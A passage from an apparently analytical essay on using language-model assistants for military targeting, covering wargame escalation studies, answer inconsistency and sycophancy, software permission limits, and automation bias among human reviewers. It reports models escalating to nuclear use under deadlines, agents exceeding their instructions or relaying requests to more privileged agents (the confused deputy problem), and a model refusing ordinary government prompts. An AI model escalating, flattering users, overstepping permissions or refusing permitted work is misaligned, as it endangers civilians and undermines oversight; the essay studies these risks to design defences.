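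The menu probably affected these results. Half of its 30 actions were strikes, which Drinkall admits may have encouraged aggression. However, the models mostly avoided civilian targets. Five of the 30 actions hit civilian sites, so picking at random would have produced about 42 such strikes among the 252 choices in each simulation (six countries choosing three actions in each of 14 turns). Llama averaged 3.47 and Gemini 0.90. The models still chose these strikes too often for anyone to pass on their advice unchecked.

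In February 2026, Payne tested newer models, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing rival nuclear powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline. Its escalation typically peaked at 175 on a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war, and it lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, its escalation typically peaked at 900, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time, and it won 75% of its games. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between scenarios may explain part of the change.

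Eight of the 30 options in Payne's games were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when losing. Adding "wait" to an assistant's list of options may therefore not be enough to make the assistant give that option due weight.

Two other tests from 2026 concern the law. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Small models, of the kind that could run on equipment in the field, had legal violation rates approaching 70%, while the leading closed models generally complied. Having a model write out its reasoning reduced violations. Models did much worse when the researchers withheld information or compressed the models, so a model that passes in a data centre would need a new test before a unit used a compressed copy in the field. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) put 519 questions based on US military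 law, rules of engagement and ethics to 21 models and also found wide differences between them.

The largest recent study is the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, published in August 2026. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In crises that could escalate, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini chose both no escalation (58%) and nuclear use (1.9%) more often than any other model, so an average level of aggression would describe it poorly. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. None of these studies covers the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November.

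### What applies to a command centre

Some researchers take these results as evidence that language models tend to escalate. Elbaum and Panter reply that simple changes reduce this tendency and that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They are right that the scores depend heavily on the set-up. Drinkall's and Payne's studies also had no human players, so they can't show whether officers given the same menus and deadlines would have done better.

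But the 57% reduction is only partly reassuring. If fewer than 50 words can make a model escalate much less, other words can presumably make it escalate more, and staff could type them without meaning to. The reduction also comes from one small model in one game. The much more capable models that Payne tested still escalated quickly when the game had a deadline.

The percentages don't apply to the farm, where the assistant advises on one vehicle, isn't competing with a rival country, and serves an officer who can think of actions that aren't on its list. The sensitivity to wording, deadlines and the list of options probably does apply, because every request for options has all three. Testers should therefore run each scenario with and without a deadline, such as "The convoy crosses at noon", and include several ways to wait in the list of options. They should repeat the tests when the Pentagon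 replaces Maven's model, since the differences between models were large in almost every study.

### Asking again

An assistant may recommend a strike at 10:00 and a patrol at 10:01 with no new information. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. Some of the disagreement may come from shuffling the answer options. Free-text answers are no more consistent. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) found that the written advice of all five models tested varied far more than differences in phrasing could explain.

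A practical check is to ask the assistant five times in separate sessions, rewording the question and shuffling the options each time, and to show the officer the count, such as "strike 3, hold the convoy 2". A split shows that the recommendation is fragile. Five matching answers are only limited evidence that it is stable, because an assistant that recommends a strike 80% of the time will do so five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ is 0.33). Lowering the temperature makes the answers match more often, but the assistant may just be repeating the same mistake.

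Models also tend to agree with the person asking. Developers train them partly on people's ratings, and people often like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable.

The military studies don't show how large this effect is. Jensen and colleagues included a local official's opinion in every question about arms control or whether to build nuclear weapons, so they had no version without it for comparison. COA-GPT revised its plans as its users asked, and its scores improved. But Goecks and Waytowich gave it only two fixed pieces of sensible feedback, so their trial doesn't show what it would do with a commander's bad idea.

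To check whether the assistant is just agreeing with the user, staff can give two fresh sessions the same records, telling one "I think this is a launcher" and the other "I think this is a farm machine". If the recommendation changes with the opinion, the officer should ask again without giving an opinion. It also helps to ask a separate session for the case against a strike, with a record number for each point. A model can produce an argument against any strike, so the officer should judge the argument by the records it cites. In the farm example, a good answer would cite the patrol's report and mention the families in the barn. If the answer contains only general remarks about uncertainty, someone should search the records again before the officer concludes that there is no case against the strike.

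## Limiting what the assistant may do

An officer has to remember to ask for the case against a strike and may well forget at three in the morning, but a limit in the software applies every time. Governments and companies often announce limits in a single sentence, such as "a human makes the decision", which engineers can't build or test until someone works out which events it should prevent. In hazard analysis, engineers list the unacceptable events, work backwards to find the ways each could happen, and write a rule to block each way. They then assign a barrier to enforce each rule, which is a person or program that can stop the error before anyone fires.

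### One hazard from end to end

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suits this work because it also covers accidents in which no part has broken. Analysts draw the system as people and programs that send commands and receive feedback. They then ask when it would be dangerous to give each command, leave it out, give it too early or too late, or continue it too long or stop it too soon. Finally, they look for the wrong or missing feedback that could lead to each case. The Patriot battery that killed the F-18 pilot in 2003, for example, launched as designed, and the danger came from an order to "ready" the launchers while the system was in automatic mode.

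Suppose an aid group opens a clinic in the farmhouse, 200 metres from the barn, and reports it at 08:30. The unacceptable outcome is a mistaken strike that kills people at the clinic. The hazard is a fire order, even a draft, for a point too close to the clinic. Drafts count because a finished draft needs only one click to take effect. Armed forces keep a no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The overall rule is that no program may create a fire order, even as a draft, unless a check of the current list for that target and weapon has just come back clear.

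| How the order could still appear | Rule | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic opened after staff copied the list | Check the live list at drafting and again at sending | Order program |
| The model gets a coordinate wrong | Take coordinates only from the target record | A form without a field for coordinates |
| The check fails, and software treats silence as "clear" | No answer means no order | Order program |
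| An officer switches to a larger weapon after the check | Any change to target, weapon or time cancels the result | Order program |
| The list has the clinic in the wrong village | Confirm each location with a second source | Staff who maintain the list |
| Headquarters cancels, but the crew never hears | An order lapses unless headquarters renews it | A clock at the launcher |

The order program is ordinary software outside the language model, and the distance check shows why. Suppose the weapon can injure people 150 metres away and the records put a clinic 200 metres from the barn. If the barn's recorded position could be wrong by 30 metres and the clinic's by 50, the two may be only 120 metres apart. The program should therefore require 150 + 30 + 50, or 230 metres, and refuse the order. A language model would probably get this sum right almost every time, but an ordinary program gets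 it right every time, and testers can confirm that by trying distances of 229 and 231 metres.

The check covers only places on the list. The barn with the families in it isn't on the list, so the order also needs a recent observation of who is nearby.

The Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, helps designers decide how much effort to put into each barrier. It grades a hazard by severity and probability. A mistaken strike on a clinic falls into the top severity category, "catastrophic", because it could kill someone. Under the standard, engineers should first try to eliminate the hazard through design, then reduce it through design changes, then add safety devices, then add warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. Removing the coordinate field ranks near the top of that order, and a policy that "staff will verify AI outputs" ranks at the bottom.

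The standard fits assistants badly in one respect, because it requires less scrutiny of software that only informs a person than of software that acts by itself. For a catastrophic hazard, engineers must analyse the most autonomous software down to its code, but for "influential" software they can stop at the requirements and architecture, plus safety testing. Engineers should grade an assistant by what people do with its output. One that writes summaries would seem to count as "influential", but it has more control than that category implies if officers accept nearly everything it proposes. Even reading the code would reveal little, because a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers. This is another reason to put the rules in a program that someone can read.

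### Seven permissions

The case for automation differs between stages of the targeting cycle. The last column gives a reasonable starting point for an assistant or agent advising on targets like the barn.

| Function | For automating it | Against | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading records | Covers more feeds than staff can | May combine facts the user isn't cleared to see | Automatic, within the user's clearance |
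| Summarising | Saves hours of reading | Can omit the fact that matters | Automatic, with sources |
| Flagging | Catches brief events at any hour | False alarms crowd out real threats | Automatic, at a tested threshold |
| Nominating | Helps with targets that soon move | Turns a guess into an official proposal | Model drafts, a named person submits |
| Pairing weapons | Compares ranges and stocks quickly | Makes a strike look settled | Only after a person confirms the nomination |
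| Drafting orders | Avoids retyping errors | Leaves one click before firing | Order program fills it in from approved records |
| Sending orders | Saves seconds under missile attack | Leaves nobody to stop an error | A person sends, and the model has no access |

Nomination is probably the hardest row to decide. If a launcher will drive away in four minutes, it may be gone before a person can submit a form. A headquarters that automates this step should at least label the result as a machine nomination and prevent it from reserving a weapon. In the last row, commanders may let a fixed-rule system fire at incoming missiles within narrow limits. A language model is little use there because it takes time to generate text and may give a different answer if run again.

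The Pentagon has promised that its Agent Network will not "autonomously select or strike targets", which clearly rules out the last row. It has also promised "clearly presented options", which could include pairing weapons with targets and drafting orders. Publishing a table like this one would settle whether the network may do either.

Limiting the assistant's permissions requires separate accounts for reading and writing. The assistant's account should be able to read target records but not change them. Its suggestions go into a separate list of proposals, and only a person can move one into the official record. The order program, never the model's software, holds the digital key for sending orders to the artillery system. Some requests that seem only to read information count as writing because they also change something. For example, asking for a new picture of a barn may move a drone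 away from a road.

Agents can get around these limits by passing requests to each other. An agent that can't nominate targets may ask one that can, and the second agent then uses its own authority on the first one's behalf. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. To prevent it, the system should attach the original requester's permissions to the request and check them at every step. A prompt that forbids nominations is not enough, because agents have exceeded their instructions in other settings, as OpenAI disclosed in October 2026.

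The defence official told Defense One that governing every agent would be nearly impossible, but also welcomed the chance for people across the department to build their own. Both views can be right because it is much easier to control the handful of programs that accept nominations and orders than the thousands of agents that might call them.

### Old and missing data

Each fact in a target record needs its own expiry time, because some go out of date faster than others. A barn stays where it is, but its use can change, and people come and go within hours. A vehicle travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 600 metres in a minute. Staff might allow a year for the barn's position, a month for its use, two hours for who is inside and ten minutes for the vehicle's position. With those limits, the launcher's position in the 09:40 image would have expired before the officer asked about it at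 10:00, and the order program would not draft anything until someone looked again.

Renewal should require a new observation, because a tired officer who can extend the time with a click will do so without checking again. But short expiry times tie up drones that could be watching something else.

When data are missing, the system should move to a safe state that the commander chose beforehand. If the target is a parked vehicle, the safe state is easy to choose. The system gives no order to fire and reports which check is missing. If an air base is under missile attack, holding fire may be deadlier, so the commander might allow a simpler defence that relies only on radar. An enemy who discovers that jamming one feed stops every strike will jam that feed, so staff also need another way to get the missing information, such as telephoning the patrol.

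Leaving a safe state can be dangerous too, as the Patriot crews found when their launchers came off standby. Restoring power, data or readiness should never also restore permission to fire, which should take a separate step.

### What three barriers are worth

If three barriers each miss 10% of errors, 1 error in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). This assumes that the barriers miss errors independently, so an error that gets past one is no harder for the next to catch.

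The no-strike check, the estimate of civilian harm and the approving officer may all rely on the same wrong address, as the checks did in Belgrade. If 5% of errors are of a kind that gets past all three, and 1 in 1,000 of the rest also get through, the total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. That is about 51 times the 0.1% expected if the checks failed independently.

| Arrangement | Errors that get through, per 100,000 |
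|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 100 |
| The same barriers, with 5% of errors defeating all three | 5,095 |
| As above, but each barrier misses only 1% of other errors | 5,000 |
| As above with 10% misses, plus a fourth barrier that relies on the same address | 5,010 |
| As above with 10% misses, plus a fourth barrier that catches 90% of whatever is left | 510 |

Making each barrier ten times better, or adding a fourth check of the same address, would barely reduce the errors here. A fourth barrier with its own information, such as a patrol that can see the clinic's sign, would cut them by 90%. Spending money on a second way to identify buildings may therefore do more good than spending it on a better classifier.

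To find shared weaknesses, engineers can list the data, sensors, software and people that each barrier depends on and look for overlaps. They can also feed known errors through the whole chain, since testing each barrier separately would miss shared weaknesses. Of 200 planted errors, independent barriers should let through none or perhaps one, while the 5% case would let through about ten.

### What official rules cover

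Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. Its January 2023 text, which may have changed since, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and it generally doesn't need those reviews.

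The directive mostly does not cover decision-support software, because it applies to weapon systems and a platform that ranks targets for an officer is not obviously one. However, its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions software that points out or prioritises possible targets, so a lawyer could argue that a tool wired directly to a launcher is part of the weapon. Even then, the software would usually not need senior review as long as an operator selected the target, and an officer who approved a strike on the irrigation rig after reading a bad summary would have done so.

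The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 pushes towards fewer limits from suppliers and faster changes of model. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every contract for AI services to include a clause allowing "any lawful use". One of the strategy's main buying criteria is that the newest models reach the force within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to repeat the tests that the earlier sections call for.

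The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to form a team to assess and oversee AI models, and to produce a common assessment framework by June 2027. These requirements can cover an assistant because they concern models and not only weapons, but a framework for assessing a model doesn't determine which of the seven permissions the model should have. The law of armed conflict applies to a strike whatever software the staff used.

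### A limit set by the supplier

Anthropic tried to limit its model by contract. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause.

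On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. When it refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also barred military contractors from doing business with the company. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

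The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and commanders, not a software company, should decide how the military fights within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction. If that is what they meant, the arrangement would not work for an air-defence crew with only a minute left to act. Michael also warned that the company might disable or alter its model during operations. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that government lawyers argued the company might cut off access at any time.

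Anthropic replied that it had never objected to any particular operation, that military decisions belong to the government, and that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

According to the court record, once Anthropic had delivered a model to the military's systems, it could not see the prompts, change the model or turn it off. This weakens the fear of a remote shutdown, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But this lack of access also meant that the contract gave little protection. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its two restrictions and no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude. A contract can't stop an order from reaching a launcher, though it can deter a customer and give a supplier grounds to sue.

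Most of the hazards would have remained even if the military had fully complied with Anthropic's terms. According to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, those terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence but required people to make any decisions on military targets. The false label at the farm, the missing families and the hurried approval would not have broken them. The contract and Directive 3000.09 both concentrate on the final decision, while most of the errors described so far happen earlier.

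A model can still refuse a request because of its training, and this is the more serious form of the Pentagon's worry. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The government is concerned about undisclosed guardrails inside the model, according to Lawfare. Testers can look for refusals before use, but they can't try every prompt. Justice Department lawyers told the court that models are too "enormous and opaque" to evaluate like hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If so, the models that replaced Claude have the same problem, which strengthens the case for barriers outside any model.

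Two courts have reached different results, partly because Hegseth used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first designation and the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Michael responded that the company was still a designated risk.

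On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the second designation remains in force for now.

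### Replacing a model in a live system

The removal order created much the same engineering problem regardless of who was right about the contract. The Jerusalem Post, citing Reuters, reported that Maven used several prompts and workflows that its builders had made with Claude. Builders adjust such prompts to get good answers from one particular model. A different model may interpret the same instruction differently, change the format of a list that another program expects, or omit the word "possible" more often.

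In mid-March, while Claude was in use in operations in Iran, Cameron Stanley said that it would take more than a month just to begin replacing it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was making Maven a permanent programme with stable funding that same month. The Pentagon was therefore becoming more dependent on the platform while it worked to remove the model.

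Michael told reporters that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Together with Stanley's estimate, this suggests that Maven changed models after the 38 days of heavy strikes on Iran. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was in several systems, according to a Korean article citing the BBC (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

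Officials describe the change as a success. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than both. His remarks also partly settle which models would run inside Maven, which CSIS could not determine. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the replacement had no operational impact. Both men had reasons to present the change favourably, and neither users' preferences nor speed shows whether the new models miss more critical facts. Nobody has published a comparison of errors before and after the change.

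A supplier can't patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a complete replacement, which, according to the court record, cloud companies and the Pentagon test with realistic prompts before operational use. If a system is already in use, engineers can also run the new model silently beside the old one. Both receive the same questions, but officers see only the old model's answers until testers have compared the two. Small differences take many cases to detect. If the old model misses 10% of critical facts and the new one misses 15%, testers would need roughly 700 facts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Staff should then switch one function at a time and keep the old model available in case the new one performs poorly, though they can't keep it past a removal deadline.

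Michael said that, regardless of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. Keeping a spare model tested and ready would help when a supplier leaves, a model starts refusing requests or a better one appears. Having a spare roughly doubles the testing, and it shouldn't count as an independent barrier, because two models trained on similar text may share errors. The order program, the no-strike check and the expiry times need only light retesting when the model changes, if they don't depend on it.

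Staff also need to be able to work without a language model. With the model switched off, they can use Maven's map and ordinary database searches. If the platform itself fails, they can use radios, telephones and paper. Retired Admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that a war without AI was possible but "less desirable". It would also be slower. If 20 people with Maven really do the work of 2,000 without it, the same 20 working by hand could do about 1% of that work. The comparison is rough, but it means the commander has to decide in advance which targets to drop. Otherwise, staff will try to keep up the pace by skipping checks.

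A no-strike list starts to go out of date as soon as it is printed, so it needs a time on every page and a telephone number for changes. Crews forget manual procedures they never use. A headquarters can measure this by switching off the model without warning during an exercise and counting how many targets its crews can still check properly in an hour.

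## Making human review effective

A headquarters has to define a proper check before it can count how many targets its crews check properly. The law of armed conflict provides most of that definition.

### What the approver has to establish

Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. A vehicle or a barn is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and attacking it would bring a definite advantage. The rule of proportionality forbids a strike, even on a genuine target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage.

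Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" the target. They must also choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. Queguiner reproduces the text in an article for the International Review of the Red Cross.

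The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The same duty to verify is Rule 16 in the Red Cross's study of customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, revised in 2023, commanders must also presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. So the officer must presume that the vehicle at the farm is an irrigation rig unless there are good grounds to believe it is a launcher, and a 4% probability is far too low.

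What the protocol requires depends heavily on the meaning of "feasible". When Algeria joined, it declared that feasibility depends on "the circumstances and the information and means available at the time", according to the text held by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. This interpretation gives more protection to an air-defence operator who had 55 seconds than to an officer who had two hours and a patrol 14 kilometres away. Better software arguably raises the standard, because a headquarters that can search all its records for contrary reports in ten seconds has little excuse for not doing so.

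The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that commanders may use AI decision support and that it could help protect civilians, for example by alerting forces to their presence. But in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence in the Military* (2025), the ICRC insists that people must make the legal judgements, check the software's output against all other reasonably available intelligence, and never use it as the only basis for a decision. Otherwise, it warns, the approver becomes a "human rubber stamp". Human Rights Watch goes further in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until governments agree on rules.

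An approval screen can turn these duties into questions.

| Question for the screen | Duty behind it | Answer at the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Apart from the software's label, what shows that this is a military objective? | Distinction | Nothing, and a patrol saw an irrigation rig there |
| What could staff still check, and how long would it take? | Verification | The patrol could look under the net before noon |
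| Who is nearby, and when did anyone last look? | Proportionality | Several families, since last night |
| What would a strike achieve, and would anything less harmful achieve it? | Proportionality, precautions | It might protect the convoy, which could also wait |
| What has changed since the request appeared? | Duty to call off | Unknown, with no image since 09:40 |

As in a summary, any question that the records can't answer should read "unknown".

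Software can help with the third question. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that suggests extra data for checks on nearby civilian sites. A targeting officer confirms or rejects the suggestions. The article reports no measured effect on casualties. A model's estimate of four civilian deaths doesn't settle whether four would be excessive, and Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, argues that heavy reliance on such models can displace human judgement on that question. The screen should therefore show the estimate and the expected military advantage side by side, without combining them into a green or red light.

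### Minutes per target

Suppose a hypothetical unit has 20 reviewers who each work one 12-hour shift a day, for a daily total of 14,400 minutes (20 × 12 × 60). The two larger workloads in the table are the daily totals that GZERO Media gives for Maven before and after it gained language models.

| Targets a day | Minutes for each | If two people review each target | If breaks and other duties also take a quarter of the time |
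|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.8 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn court declaration in which the Pentagon's AI chief says that a government version of Grok contributed to Maven workflows used against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. That averages 500 targets a day, which is close to the smallest workload.

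A commander can also start from the time a good review takes. If each review takes 20 minutes, a team of 20 with ten reviewers on duty at any time can handle 720 targets a day. Handling 5,000 would require 139 reviewers. In busy hours, the time available for each review can fall well below the daily average. If 300 requests arrive in one hour, the ten reviewers on duty have two minutes for each, even if the average for the day is 14 minutes.

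These calculations overstate the problem for targets that staff have studied for months, as they had for many of the first strikes on Iran, because a reviewer on the day may only need to check what has changed. But for a target that software found that morning, those few minutes could be the only human review. More time alone isn't enough, because an officer who has only the assistant's paragraph can't discover much more in 14 minutes than in three.

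### How people use a machine's advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice that was said to come from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the overall pattern is more useful to a commander than the exact rates. The pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an officer more trusting without making them much better at spotting errors.

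Holbrook and colleagues (2024) report a harsher result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one of them and decided whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. The pictures were deliberately hard to remember, which made participants unusually easy to sway.

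Expertise helps reviewers resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group gave the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

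Language models may make the problem worse because their output is persuasive. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that developers optimise many of them for user engagement, which can encourage deference, and that ordinary model tests don't measure how people behave under stress. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with advice from a ChatGPT model. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, while doctors who received only correct advice scored 85%. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

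Advice often improves decisions. When Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, AI advice made them more accurate on average. But it also led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat that standard when people were better than the AI at the task, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. If classifiers overtake analysts at reading images, an officer who only looks at the same image again could therefore make the result worse.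 The officer adds most by contributing information the classifier lacks, such as the patrol's report.

Organisations also shape how far people trust a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a CSET study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, compared the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of Aegis, and also examined cases from cars and airliners. It found that the Army had trusted automatic operation more than the Navy, which kept people more closely involved. These are case studies, so they suggest causes but give no error rates, and the Vincennes shows that close human involvement can also fail. No public experiment has measured how well serving officers catch false nominations in Maven.

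### Seven ways to strengthen a review

The officer can record a judgement before seeing the software's answer. In the farm example, the officer would look at the images and choose "launcher", "farm machine" or "can't tell" before the label appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such designs on 199 people. The designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who gave their own judgement first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. So this measure will sometimes make an officer reject good advice, and Holbrook's participants show that an officer may still abandon an early answer when confidently contradicted.

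Having officers record their own judgement before they see the software's answer becomes less effective when they click "can't tell" every time to reach the answer sooner. It may also fail from the start if only flagged objects reach the screen, because officers then already know the software's answer. Mixing in some objects that the software didn't flag would prevent this.

A study using a simulated military task supports showing reviewers the underlying evidence. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) asked participants to match friendly units to enemy targets. Some saw organised information, and others also saw recommendations. When the automation was wrong, recommendations reduced accuracy more than information did, and the reduction was greater when the automation was usually reliable. An approval screen should therefore open with the images, their times and the patrol's report, and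 show the recommendation only after a click. Showing too many records will defeat the purpose, because a tired officer faced with 40 will read the summary instead. Software that picks only the clearest launcher-like image can also mislead an officer who believes they are seeing raw evidence.

Requiring a written reason works only if someone checks whether the reason is accurate. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students in a flight simulation made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Making them accountable for other things, such as speed, did not reduce these errors. Officers soon start pasting in phrases like "target confirmed by imagery", and an officer with a language model can have it write the reason. A better form requires the officer to cite one record that the software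 did not use and to state what would have changed their mind.

Adding a second reviewer may not help much. Skitka and colleagues also compared two-person crews with individuals and found that the crews were about as prone to automation bias. Each officer may relax because the other is checking. For the check to be independent, the second officer should start from different sources and not see the first officer's decision. A bipartisan House bill from July 2026 would write part of this into law by requiring staff to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Non-AI sources are becoming scarcer as AI tools process more of the intelligence, so a headquarters may have to deliberately keep some patrol reports and analysts outside the system.

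Exercises can include known false targets, which is how airports test the people who watch X-ray screens. The main difficulty is that people miss rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search pictures for a tool among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An exercise in which half the nominations are false will therefore overstate how well reviewers catch false targets in real work. Small exercises also prove little. An officer who catches all ten planted errors could still have a true catch rate as low as about 74%, because a reviewer with that rate would catch all ten about one time in 20. Staff also learn to recognise planted targets by recycled coordinates or an odd format. Planted targets should never enter a live system, because one that nobody withdraws could lead to a strike.

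A cap on approvals per hour limits the damage from a surge in requests. One model is the American rule for laboratories that screen for cervical cancer, which allows a technician at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, and forbids employers to treat that number as a performance target. A military cap could easily turn into a quota, or an emergency exemption could become permanent. The rule also has to specify what happens to requests above the cap. They should wait in order of urgency, though this could delay the response to a real launcher. The ICRC supports deliberate slowing at certain points to preserve "tactical patience", but the pathologists' results give only weak evidence that extra time alone reduces automation bias.

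Finally, officers need protection when they refuse to approve a strike. Refusal should take no more clicks or paperwork than approval, and a senior officer outside the strike cell should hear any complaint about a refusal. The evidence is indirect. In a study of hospital wards, Edmondson (1996) found that better-led nursing teams reported more medication errors, probably because the nurses felt safe to report them. A rise in refusals after a commander introduces such protection may also be a good sign. The protection won't work if performance reviews still reward officers for the number of targets they clear. Rewarding refusals would be a mistake too, since the easiest way to earn the reward would be to refuse strikes needed to defend the convoy.

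### Training the operators

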